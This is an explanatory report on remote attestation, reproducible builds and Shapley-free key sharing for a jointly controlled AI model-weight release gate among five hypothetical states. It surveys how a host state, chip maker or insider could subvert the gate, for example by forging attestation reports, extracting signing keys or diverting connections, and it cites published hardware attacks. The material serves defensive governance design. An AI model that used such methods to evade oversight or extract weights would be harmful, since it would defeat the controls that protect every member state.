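# Remote attestation and reproducible builds for jointly controlled AI enforcement software

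## What member states need to verify

Remote attestation and reproducible builds are two ways of checking software that somebody else controls. In remote attestation, a machine sends a remote party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical program whenever people use the same source, tools and instructions, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare the results. Security engineers developed both methods for ordinary computing, and AI governance researchers have since adopted them for a harder case, in which several governments depend on one program and at least one might gain by altering it.

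Enforcement software checks members' signatures and then releases or withholds something valuable. In a jointly run AI laboratory, that may be computing power or a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it. Suppose the founding treaty requires four of five governments to sign before weights leave the laboratory. A program counts the signatures, so anyone who can alter that program can change the rule in practice without amending the treaty.

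### A laboratory with five members

A hypothetical laboratory has five member states. State A hosts the data centre, state B is home to the chip maker, and states C, D and E have neither. Model weights can leave only through a release gate, which needs signatures from four of the five states.

The closest published proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan for building AI that could do essentially all economically useful human work. The project would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes and host half of the data centres. Releasing weights would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.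 The stated purpose is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project succeeds, and State A poses the same problem for its partners.

The laboratory wants to run a new model at a second site, in D. The weights are stored encrypted on A's disks, so the gate guards the decryption key. Staff draft a request that lists the destination, an expiry date, a serial number and the hash of the weight file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. Finding two files with the same hash is infeasible, so including it ties the request to this model alone.

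Each government that agrees to a request signs it digitally with a private key. Anyone can then use the linked public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that request. The check fails if someone changes even a word of the request afterwards.

The gate stores the five members' public keys and uses them to check each signature as it arrives. It opens only if at least four members have validly signed the request, and it then sends the decryption key to the machine in D.

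Everything a cheat would want to change is in the program or its settings. An operator could lower the required number of signatures from four to one, or replace C's public key with one of A's own. A few test requests would not reliably expose either change, because the gate would still open for every request that four members had properly signed.

The gate also needs protection from the people who run the building, because an administrator of an ordinary server can read a decryption key from its memory. The usual protection is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, describes the program as isolated even from the hardware's owner. Splitting the key among the members, similar to Forethought's plan, helps too,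 but some machine must eventually handle the decrypted weights, and a malicious program on that machine can copy them.

Programmers write the gate as source code, which other programmers can read and debate. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into instructions the processor executes, which people can read only with great effort. This compiled program runs on top of firmware, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes as code generally responsible for a device's lower-level functions. Some firmware runs before anything else loads, so corrupt firmware can undermine every program above it. A state therefore needs to check the firmware as well as the gate's own code.

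### Five claims, and how each can fail

Each state must be able to check five claims for itself.

| | Claim | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The source code does what the members agreed | Joint audit |
| 2 | The compiled program came from that source code | Reproducible builds, repeated by independent rebuilders |
| 3 | The machines run that program | Remote attestation |
| 4 | Every state sees the same version | Transparency log with witnesses |
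| 5 | The software changes only with members' consent | Updates that need members' signatures, with protection against rollback |

Hashes link these checks. Auditors approve source code with a particular hash. Rebuilders compile that code into a program, which has its own hash. The machine reports the hash of the software it loaded, which should match the program's. The members sign the approved hashes, which are published in a log. If any link is missing, the enforcement system could break the agreed rules even though every other check passes.

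If a gate's source code counts valid signatures without checking that they come from different members, A can open the gate by signing one request four times. All five states could compile the published code and confirm that the data centre runs it, and the bug would still be there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out four steps for each layer of a verification system: disclose the design, verify that the disclosed design is the authentic one, test it thoroughly for weaknesses, and fix or otherwise address what the tests find.

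Even a perfect audit of the source code doesn't cover the compiled program that processors run. Suppose A's build server adds a few instructions during compilation, so that any request with a certain serial number is approved with only one signature. The reviewers can't find the addition in the source code, because it exists only in the compiled program. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), reproducible builds protect traditional software against this class of attack. Trained models aren't reproducible in this way, because drivers and other software beneath a training run can alter its numerical results. The members can therefore rebuild the gate and compare the result with A's build, but for the weights they can do little more than record a hash.

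Even if C rebuilds the program and gets the right hash, it has checked only a file on its own computer. A may have installed a different program on the server that holds the decryption key. Attestation addresses this with a report from the server. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the report as tying a measurement of the running software to the identity of the hardware. A measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded as the machine loads it. The device signs the report with a built-in key, and C compares the measurement with the hash from its own build.

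The fourth failure involves two machines. One runs the release that B, C and D have examined, and it answers their queries. The other, which controls access to the real weights, runs a different release under the same version number. E receives the source code for this second release, which contains a planted flaw that E's small team overlooks. Each state's audit, rebuild and attestation agree with one another. The four states would have caught the substitution at once if they had compared hashes. A transparency log, which is an append-only record whose operator cannot alter past entries without detection, makes that comparison routine. Witnesses sign the log's current state after checking that it extends the earlier one, which makes it hard for the operator to show different histories to different readers.

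The last failure is the reinstallation of an old version. If the members approve version 3, find a flaw in it and replace it with version 4, A could reinstall version 3 and exploit the flaw. Version 3 would still be authentic and signed by all five governments. Returning to an earlier version must therefore require the members' consent, just as upgrading does. Petrie and Aarne describe the standard defence, in which a device runs firmware only if its version number exceeds a value in secure memory.

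### Who might cheat

The members need to plan for five kinds of adversary: the host state, the chip maker's home state, a colluding minority, an insider and an outsider.

A has the machines, so it can try to tamper with them. Ansari accepts that a state with a specialised semiconductor laboratory can edit a chip's circuits or probe its wiring, but judges that doing so to thousands of chips is economically implausible. That is much less reassuring for a release gate, which may run on a handful of chips, than for an agreement about large training runs, which need thousands. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an attacker who wants to take a powerful model out of protected hardware may need to compromise only one device. A can also switch the gate off, which verification can reveal but not prevent.

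B could compromise the hardware without entering the building, because its chip maker could plant a flaw in the design or keep copies of the keys that sign attestations. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because one flaw spreads through a whole production run. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite a survey from the same year which concluded that no single check on a chip's design or fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They therefore designed a network monitor for data centres that contains no processor both sides have to trust.

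A and B together cast two of the five votes and control all the hardware. Baker and colleagues plan for such alliances, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work against the verifier under a government's direction. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually consider. Ordinary commercial security trusts at least one of those parties.

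The voting rule requires signatures from four of the five states to open the gate. Three states cannot open it on their own, so they have a motive to attack the software that enforces the rule. Two states, however, can block a release by refusing to sign. If software updates need the same four signatures, two states can also block the repair of a flaw that they are secretly exploiting.

Insiders may not be acting for any government. An engineer on the build team, a data-centre technician or an official who keeps a state's signing key can each do damage while appearing to do normal work. Outsiders, such as a non-member state or a criminal group, have no vote and no legitimate access, and mostly want a copy of the weights. Ansari thinks well-resourced groups outside government could carry out some physical attacks with commercially available tools. Petrie and Aarne describe one such attack,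 in which the attacker disturbs a chip's voltage at the instant it checks the signature on its firmware, causing an unprotected device to accept a false signature. This requires physical access to the machine, so an outsider has good reason to recruit an insider.

### Members that cannot do the checking

C, D and E may have the right to verify all five claims but employ nobody who can verify any of them. Reading attestation evidence, auditing firmware and repeating a build require specialists, who tend to live where the chips and data centres are. Ansari cites earlier research finding that countries with little AI computing power are poorly placed to shape how AI develops, and that those with none have little prospect of gaining influence through rules on computing power.

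The obvious remedy is for C, D and E to fund one team to audit and rebuild the software for all three. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and a coalition that agrees on a shared authority can use the same evidence as a basis for trust across borders. A would then have one team to deceive or bribe instead of three, but one competent team is probably worth more than three nominal ones.

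Aarne and Petrie suggest a different approach for hardware. Rival blocs would each supply an overlapping component, so that a backdoor in one could not take effect without the other. States outside both blocs could trust the result if they trusted the blocs not to collude. In the five-state laboratory, E's confidence would then depend on A and B remaining suspicious of each other.

### Proposals so far

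*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early survey of ways to make claims about AI verifiable, included remote attestation as a way to show which version of a program is running. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed flexHEG in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which gave the idea of joint control by states a more definite form. Their design encloses each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor that enforces agreed rules. This takes the place of a trusted third party, which international politics lacks. A quorum of authorised parties would sign each firmware update, and chip owners could compile the firmware from open source code themselves. They wrote that it was unclear whether a state could break into the best existing enclosures.

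Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, wrote that trusted execution environments could be used to let only mutually approved code run when one country tests another's model. They doubted that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and they judged most of the mechanisms they reviewed to be years away from use.

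Three further flexHEG reports followed in 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), left open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described "model locking", which is closer to the release gate: chips encrypt weights during training, and a national or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. Funding was scarce; Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024. They also warned that many of the technologies in their own plan did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attack.

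*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four would require an authority's approval before a training run. None of the categories in its comparison covers who checks the control software itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes up an older comparison between multi-signature control and permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon inert until several authorised people agree. It concludes that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over the enforcement layer.

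No group of states has built such a system. Ansari gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative", and states, "No prototype exists." Open questions include how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory does not answer. Some parts are further along. Ansari rates attestation that builds on existing commercial hardware as near-term, while a version that can resist a state in possession of the machine still needs research.

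## How remote attestation works

State C has no machines in A's data centre, so it depends on remote attestation to learn which program the release gate there is running.

Ordinary businesses can also use this procedure. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that refuses to transact with a system unless it knows the system is in a good state. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the document as RFC 9334. The document defines roles and messages but no specific protocol, so it can describe hardware from any manufacturer.

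### The five roles

| Role | Task | In the five-state laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The release gate's server in A |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A server that each state runs at home |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | Each state's key server, which holds a share of the decryption key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker in B |
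| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The members' rebuilders |

One machine can fill several roles. For example, C can run its verifier and key server on the same computer, in which case it needs no protocol between them.

Each verifier's owner writes the policy that the verifier applies. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. C makes that choice in its policy. For example, C might reject any processor whose firmware is older than a certain version, even if A's policy accepts it.

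### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads the release gate. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it.

The order matters because a corrupt bootloader could misreport everything that loads after it. But the read-only program records the bootloader's hash before the bootloader runs. The design must then keep the bootloader from altering that entry.

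Many machines protect the record with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that ordinary software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, using this formula:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The register resets to a fixed value, here zero, when the machine restarts. A TPM takes no measurements itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so the result also depends on the software that supplies them.

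Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, but a toy hash shows the principle. It joins a two-digit register to a two-digit measurement, divides the four-digit result by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the approved measurements are 41 for the bootloader, 27 for the kernel and 63 for the gate. An engineer in A then changes one byte of the kernel, and its measurement goes from 27 to 80.

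| Component loaded | Approved software | One byte of the kernel changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Kernel | 4127 → 53 | 4180 → 09 |
| Release gate | 5363 → 28 | 0963 → 90 |

The gate's own code is the same in both columns, but the final register value is 90 instead of 28 because each value feeds into the next.

The toy hash is easy to cheat. The engineer could extend the register from 90 with an invented measurement of 49, since 9049 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 28. With a real hash function, finding such a measurement is infeasible.

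The final register shows that something changed, but not what. The machine therefore also sends a list of the individual measurements. C applies the formula to the list, checks that the result matches the signed register, and can then see that the kernel's measurement is the one that changed.

No earlier stage measures the program in read-only memory. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust". It generates no evidence about itself, and somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. A trusted execution environment removes some of the later links. The processor measures the program's initial memory when it creates the environment, so C can leave the host's bootloader and operating system out of its calculation, but must include any operating system that runs inside the environment.

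### One attestation, step by step

C first sends the gate a nonce, a long random number that C has never used before. Without a nonce, A could save a good report on Monday, install a different program on Tuesday and send C the old report. A signature that covers the nonce must have been made after C generated the nonce.

Two other common ways to show that a report is fresh suit the laboratory less well than a nonce. The first is a timestamp, which needs a trustworthy clock, but many trusted execution environments have only an outside clock, which A controls. The second is a marker that a distributor sends to all participants at the start of each new period. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an attacker who tampers with these markers could keep all participants in one period indefinitely. With a nonce, C relies only on its own random numbers and clock.

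The gate then creates a new key pair inside its trusted execution environment and keeps the private key there. At the gate's request, the hardware produces and signs a single report containing the measurements, C's nonce and the hash of the new public key.

C's verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a given public key. In a typical chain, the chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs a certificate for this processor's key, and the processor's key signs the report. C obtained the root public key in advance, so it can check every link. It also checks that the chip maker hasn't revoked any certificates. This assumes that nobody has forged or stolen a hardware key.

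Finally, C compares the measurements with its reference values, which come from independent builds of the approved source code. The simplest policy requires an exact match. A policy can also accept any value from a set, which is useful if the members have approved two versions during a changeover. If any check fails, the machine gets nothing, because a relying party treats every machine as non-compliant until it has a valid result for that machine.

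The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. If the machine reports how long before signing it took them, C can apply a stricter test, adapted here from RFC 9334:

(time of check − time C sent the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < limit

C measures the first difference with its own clock but relies on the machine to report the second. Suppose the gate replies in four seconds but last started 30 days ago. It passes a ten-second limit on the first difference alone but fails a one-day limit on the sum of the two. C could then ask for a restart, which would produce new measurements. The test is useful only if C has reason to believe the age the machine reports.

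### Releasing the key

A failed check gives C grounds for complaint, but A still has the machine. Attestation-gated key release gives the check some practical effect, because the machine can't decrypt the weights without something the other states hold. Birkholz and colleagues describe a commercial version in which a manufacturer puts an encrypted machine-learning model on the devices of its customers, who are among the potential attackers. The manufacturer's server sends the decryption key only after a device passes attestation.

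In the laboratory, the five states split the decryption key so that any four shares can rebuild it. The standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, uses a random cubic polynomial whose value at zero is the key, and gives each state a different point on the curve. Any four points are enough to determine the cubic and recover the key, but with only three, every possible key remains equally likely.

When the gate starts, it requests shares from all five key servers. Each server sends its own nonce, checks the resulting report and encrypts its share with the public key from that report. Only the program inside the trusted execution environment has the matching private key, so A's network can carry the shares but A's staff can't read them. Once four shares have arrived, the gate rebuilds the decryption key in protected memory. If A installs an altered gate, the measurement no longer matches, and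 the other four servers don't send their shares. A then has only one share, or two if B colludes, which is too few to rebuild the key.

The arrangement makes restarts less reliable. If C's and D's servers are both offline after a power cut, the gate can't recover the key, even if its request is legitimate.

The gate must run the same check before it sends the key to the second site in D, because otherwise it could hand the key to a machine that copies out the decrypted weights. This time D's machine is the attester, and the gate is both verifier and relying party.

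In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside hardware-isolated environments, released an open standard for this kind of exchange called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a server called a key broker first sends the machine a single-use challenge. The machine replies with evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for receiving the secret. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness, then encrypts the secret, a decryption key, so that only that program can open it. The model's builder can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

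OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the standard's test suite also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. Pogorelec explains that passing them confirms that the code's logic works as written, but testing the hardware requires a separate run on the machine that a builder plans to use. Under the standard, a builder's broker decides whether to trust a customer's machine, whereas the laboratory would need five brokers under five governments, each holding only a share.

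### One verifier or five

Sharing one verifier, run by A or by the chip maker in B, would be cheaper for the members. RFC 9334 describes a suitable layout called the passport model. The machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to each relying party, much as a traveller shows a passport at a border. Each state then needs only the verifier's public key and doesn't have to interpret evidence that differs between chip makers.

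A shared verifier would also let one official defeat the whole scheme. Anyone who can change the verifier's reference values can make it pass an altered gate, and all five key servers would then release their shares. The states could require the verifier to attest to its own software first, but somebody has to check that attestation, and if each state checks it for itself, each needs its own verifier anyway.

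In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to each relying party, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts. If each state runs its own verifier, A must deceive or corrupt three foreign verifiers to get the three shares it lacks. With B's help, A must deceive or corrupt only two others.

Those numbers hold only if the verifiers fail independently. If C, D and E all install the same verification program, one bug in it could give A their three shares, for a total of four with its own. They are safer using programs from different teams, even if each program is a little less polished. All five verifiers may still depend on the same chip maker's root key, and adding more verifiers would not remove that dependence.

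Sending evidence to five governments also exposes more information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can reveal that a device runs a weak version of its firmware, which helps an attacker choose a method. This seems a minor drawback for the gate, since the members are entitled to examine its software anyway.

### Combining evidence from processors and accelerators

The gate only counts signatures and handles keys, so an ordinary processor is enough. The machine in D has to run the model, so it needs AI accelerators, whose memory will hold the decrypted weights. A report from D's processor doesn't cover the firmware on its accelerators, and a report from an accelerator doesn't identify the program sending it work.

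Two valid reports are not enough if they could come from different machines. D might obtain a good processor report from the server being checked and a good accelerator report from another rack, while the accelerators attached to the server run altered firmware. Using the same nonce for both reports shows only that both are recent, because D can pass the nonce to any machine.

RFC 9334 covers this under composite devices and gives the example of a large network router made of several modules. Each module produces its own evidence. A lead module collects it, adds evidence about the layout of the whole device and sends everything to the verifier. In D's server, the measured program on the processor would be the lead module. It would open an encrypted session with each accelerator, check that the accelerator's report comes from the device at the other end of that session, and include the accelerators'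 identities in the evidence that the processor signs. The gate can then reject the server if any accelerator is missing from the list or has the wrong firmware.

### Measuring the settings and the signing keys

Attestation must also cover the required number of signatures and the list of members' public keys. If these are in a file that nobody measures, A can change them without changing the program's hash.

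The gate's server therefore has to extend its register with the settings as well as the code:

settings measurement = H(required signatures || key of A || key of B || key of C || key of D || key of E)

The members must fix the order and format exactly, or honest states will calculate different reference values. They must also agree which hardware settings to check. Some processors can start a trusted execution environment in a debugging mode that lets the operator read its memory, and a policy that doesn't check for this mode would approve a gate whose secrets the operator can read.

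Measuring the keys makes them slower to replace. If C loses its signing key and issues a new one, the settings measurement changes, and the key servers will refuse the restarted gate until their owners accept a new reference value. During that time, A can't use the emergency to substitute a key of its own.

### Diverted connections

C must also know that it is talking to the machine that produced the report. Many systems send the evidence during the handshake of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. The handshake is the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

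In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that an attacker can silently redirect such a connection to a compromised machine. The client checks genuine evidence from a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a different one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

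The discovery was several months old by then. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) date their first report to a vendor to October 2025 and the public vulnerability record to 26 March 2026. The record gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The record's title refers to an attacker who has extracted the connection's temporary keys, so the attack requires more than control of the network. That requirement offers little protection when the suspected attacker owns the building. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* had also found diversion attacks on two designs, one of them Intel's.

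The charter of the IETF's working group on attested connections, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that binds attestation to a TLS connection without changing TLS itself, and for formal analysis of the design while the specification is still being written. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. By 20 September the group had adopted one document, on goals and use cases, but had not yet chosen among several competing drafts for the protocol.

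Sardar and colleagues want developers to send evidence after the handshake, once the encrypted connection exists. They argue that most uses need repeated attestation anyway, so attesting during the handshake adds complexity for little benefit. A rival draft combines attestation during and after the handshake. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) offers a candidate protocol for attesting after the handshake.

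The key servers already have some protection, because they encrypt each share with a public key from the signed report. If A diverts the connection, it receives a message that only the genuine gate can decrypt. This protection fails if A can extract the matching private key from the gate.

### What a valid report leaves open

A report shows which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and in the laboratory "good" means whatever the members approved.

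A program can also change after it loads. Suppose an attacker takes control of the gate by sending it a malformed request that exploits a bug. Measured boot recorded the program at startup, and the attack loads no new file, so the register keeps its approved value. Challenging the gate every minute wouldn't expose the attack, because each report would repeat the same startup measurements.

Frequent challenges are more useful against a temporary swap. A could run the approved firmware while C is checking, restart with a different version for an hour, and switch back before the next check. C can detect this if the signed report includes a count of restarts, as a TPM's does. If two reports show the same count and the same register value, the machine didn't restart between them. If an operator can replace firmware without a restart, every replacement must also extend the register before the new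 code runs.

Continuity matters even more for the machines that run AI models. Baker and colleagues propose that security features in AI chips could log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis. Such a log is complete only if the firmware that writes it was present the whole time, so correct reports at the start and end aren't enough. Even when inspectors can verify the system software, Baker and colleagues consider verifying the workload's code and the location of models and data an open research challenge when an operator tries to disguise them.

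The hardware watchdog described in RFC 9334 could enforce regular checks. It is a protected timer that forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh attestation results. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as a defence against malicious software that blocks updates by preventing a reboot. In the gate, it could clear the decryption key from memory whenever the members' verifiers stopped sending approvals. However, an outage at the verifiers would also shut down an uncompromised gate.

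Remote attestation also doesn't establish where a processor is, since the processor produces the same report in A's data centre and on a military base. Location matters because physical possession makes many attacks easier. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can store the keys of individual devices, instead of accepting every device that a manufacturer endorses. The members could inspect the gate's servers at installation and accept only those, which would stop A from substituting another genuine machine but not from moving an accepted one. C could time the replies to limit how far away a server could be, since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. But if the chip needs up to 100 milliseconds to sign, the delay could hide up to 15,000 kilometres of distance.

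The laboratory's second site raises a similar problem, because a state runs both the model and the hardware there. *Beyond Training* considers operators who subvert attestation or lie about which model they are running. It rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state in that position, although 15 of them build on technology already in commercial production.

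Attestation covers only machines that somebody presents for checking. If A copied the weights during training, before anyone encrypted them, it could run them on a server that never contacts the gate. Baker and colleagues treat detecting such use as a separate task that includes accounting for the use of known data centres and searching for hidden ones. Besides features in the chips, they suggest network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They designed these methods for operations that use thousands of chips for months. A single server with a stolen copy would draw too little power to stand out, so the other members would probably depend on someone in A who knew about the server and was willing to report it.

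## Trusting the chips that sign attestations

Every attestation report depends on a key that a chip maker has certified. In the five-state laboratory, the chip maker is in B and the chip is in A. C can check the gate's report correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the chip maker certifies a false key or A extracts a genuine one.

### The chip maker's root key

AMD's arrangement for its server processors is typical. Their trusted execution environment, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a certificate chain that runs from AMD's root key, through a key for each processor family, to each chip's own key. AMD runs the service that distributes the certificates.

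Suppose B's government orders its chip maker to help defeat the gate. The company could create a key on an ordinary computer and certify it as the key of a genuine chip. That computer could then sign a report containing the approved measurements and C's nonce while running any program. The verifiers in C, D and E would accept the report because they all check certificates against the same root key. The company could do this without finding a flaw in a real chip or copying its key.

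If C recognises inspected chips by identifier, B's company can still get around the check, because it decides what identifier to write in a certificate. Recording the chip's public key is safer, but AMD's keys change with the firmware, so C would need a new one after each update. The members could send representatives after every update to watch the machine sign a test report and record the key that verifies the report.

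AMD also offers cloud companies a different kind of signing key. AMD keeps the secrets behind these keys, and their certificates don't identify the chip. Asad and colleagues consider the two kinds equivalent as proof that the hardware is genuine. The laboratory should still refuse the cloud keys, because they hide which machine signed the attestation and give AMD another secret it could misuse.

Using SEV-SNP means trusting AMD's factories, its handling of the root key and the firmware of its security processor. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. A commercial customer may accept that, but C has a specific reason to worry about AMD.

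### Keys tied to firmware versions

AMD derives each chip's signing key from secrets fused into the silicon and from the version numbers of its firmware. Updating the firmware therefore gives the chip a new key, which nobody can calculate from the old one.

A one-way hash chain can provide this protection. In a simplified chip with five possible firmware versions, the chain starts from the root secret:

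s5 = H(root secret)

s4 = H(s5)

s3 = H(s4)

s2 = H(s3)

s1 = H(s2)

When the chip starts version 3 of the firmware, it gives that version only s3. Another one-way step turns s3 into a signing key. Version 3 can hash s3 to compute s2 and s1, but it can't reverse the hash to compute s4. Real chips need a more complicated calculation, because AMD tracks four or five version numbers for different parts of the firmware.

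The ability to calculate older keys is useful just after an update, because a chip can run the new firmware but keep signing with the previous version's key until AMD has made the new certificate available. The attestation report lists both versions. C should apply its minimum firmware version to the version whose key signed the report, because a flaw in that version could have exposed the key.

| What leaks | Versions whose reports an attacker can forge | C's remedy |
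|---|---|---|
| Signing key for version 3 | 3 | Require version 4 or later |
| s3 | 1, 2 and 3 | Require version 4 or later |
| Root secret | All, including versions not yet written | Reject the chip |

An update can't replace a secret fused into silicon, so a chip whose root secret has leaked can never again prove what it is running.

### Breaks since 2025

Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, exposed data that the processor was supposed to keep confidential. All three required physical access to the server. Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use WireTap and Battering RAM against the attestation keys of SGX, one of its trusted execution environments. It did not plan to register a vulnerability, because its memory encryption was meant to give only limited protection against physical attackers. It said a feature in newer processors offers some additional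 protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

TEE.fail affected newer servers from both Intel and AMD. Intel kept its existing position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also planned no mitigations, as it stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It had given the same answer a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, which relies on the processors' protection. The machine in D therefore has the same weakness as the gate.

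Another physical attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the attack could pass off old contents of protected memory as current on both Intel and AMD processors.

Other attacks need only control of the server's software. One AMD advisory describes a flaw that let a local administrator compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD issued a firmware fix. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that, according to Tom's Hardware, gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10 and listed the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require for each affected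 processor.

Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only if attackers can't sign reports for newer firmware. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that they could on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The researchers extracted the root secret, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. Asad and colleagues attribute the break to a chain of firmware vulnerabilities and say the key derivation itself was sound. AMD has patched the initial weakness, but the patch doesn't help if someone has already copied the secret.

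AMD's August advisory, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), appears to concern the same research. AMD says the attack requires physical access and is out of scope, while the researchers call it software-only. AMD still released mitigations for Milan and later generations, and a flag in the attestation report shows whether they are present. The disagreement hardly matters for the laboratory, because A controls both the building and the server's software. A could have copied the secret before installing the patch, and a forged report could include the flag, so C should refuse to accept Milan chips.

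In November, an attack called Mior again made it possible to forge AMD attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that Mior also let a malicious host change protected memory, and that a related attack, Skyfall, exposed data. University teams found many of the breaks since 2025 and told the manufacturers, but a government that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

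### When the host is a party to the agreement

AMD and Intel say their products don't protect against someone who tampers with a running server. This is a reasonable limit for most cloud customers. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the server software usually owns the building too, so SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers from that company's software but depends on the same company to keep the servers physically secure.

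*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the cloud company that runs the data centre as a disinterested third party, which would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. A, by contrast, has a strong interest in the weights. If it extracts them once, the other members can't take them back, so A might attack even if it expected to be found out the next day. A could afford the equipment, since the paper puts the cost of some demonstrated physical attacks below $1,000.

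"Out of scope" means only that the manufacturer makes no promise. Intel advises those relying on a platform to understand how well it is physically protected. AMD has started to add some defences, including a memory check at start-up whose result appears in the attestation report. The members still need their own physical security, such as a locked room with guards from several states.

They could also put the gate in a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne distinguish an enclosure that shows signs of tampering from one that permanently disables the device before an attacker can extract its keys. Visible signs are enough if the aim is to detect cheating on many devices. Such signs would probably come too late for the gate, so its enclosure should destroy the keys as soon as it detects an intrusion.

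### Tying a chip to a site or an owner

Because attestation doesn't establish where a processor is, an attacker could present a machine on a workbench as one in a guarded data centre.

Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second root of trust. The processor's report carries the chip maker's certificate, while a TPM in the same server produces a separate report under a certificate from the data centre's owner. Software inside the protected virtual machine links the two reports, and the verifier checks that they describe the same start-up on the same machine, so an attacker can't combine genuine reports from different machines. The prototype runs on Intel processors in Google's cloud. SEV-SNP can't support the same design yet, because it measures software only at launch.

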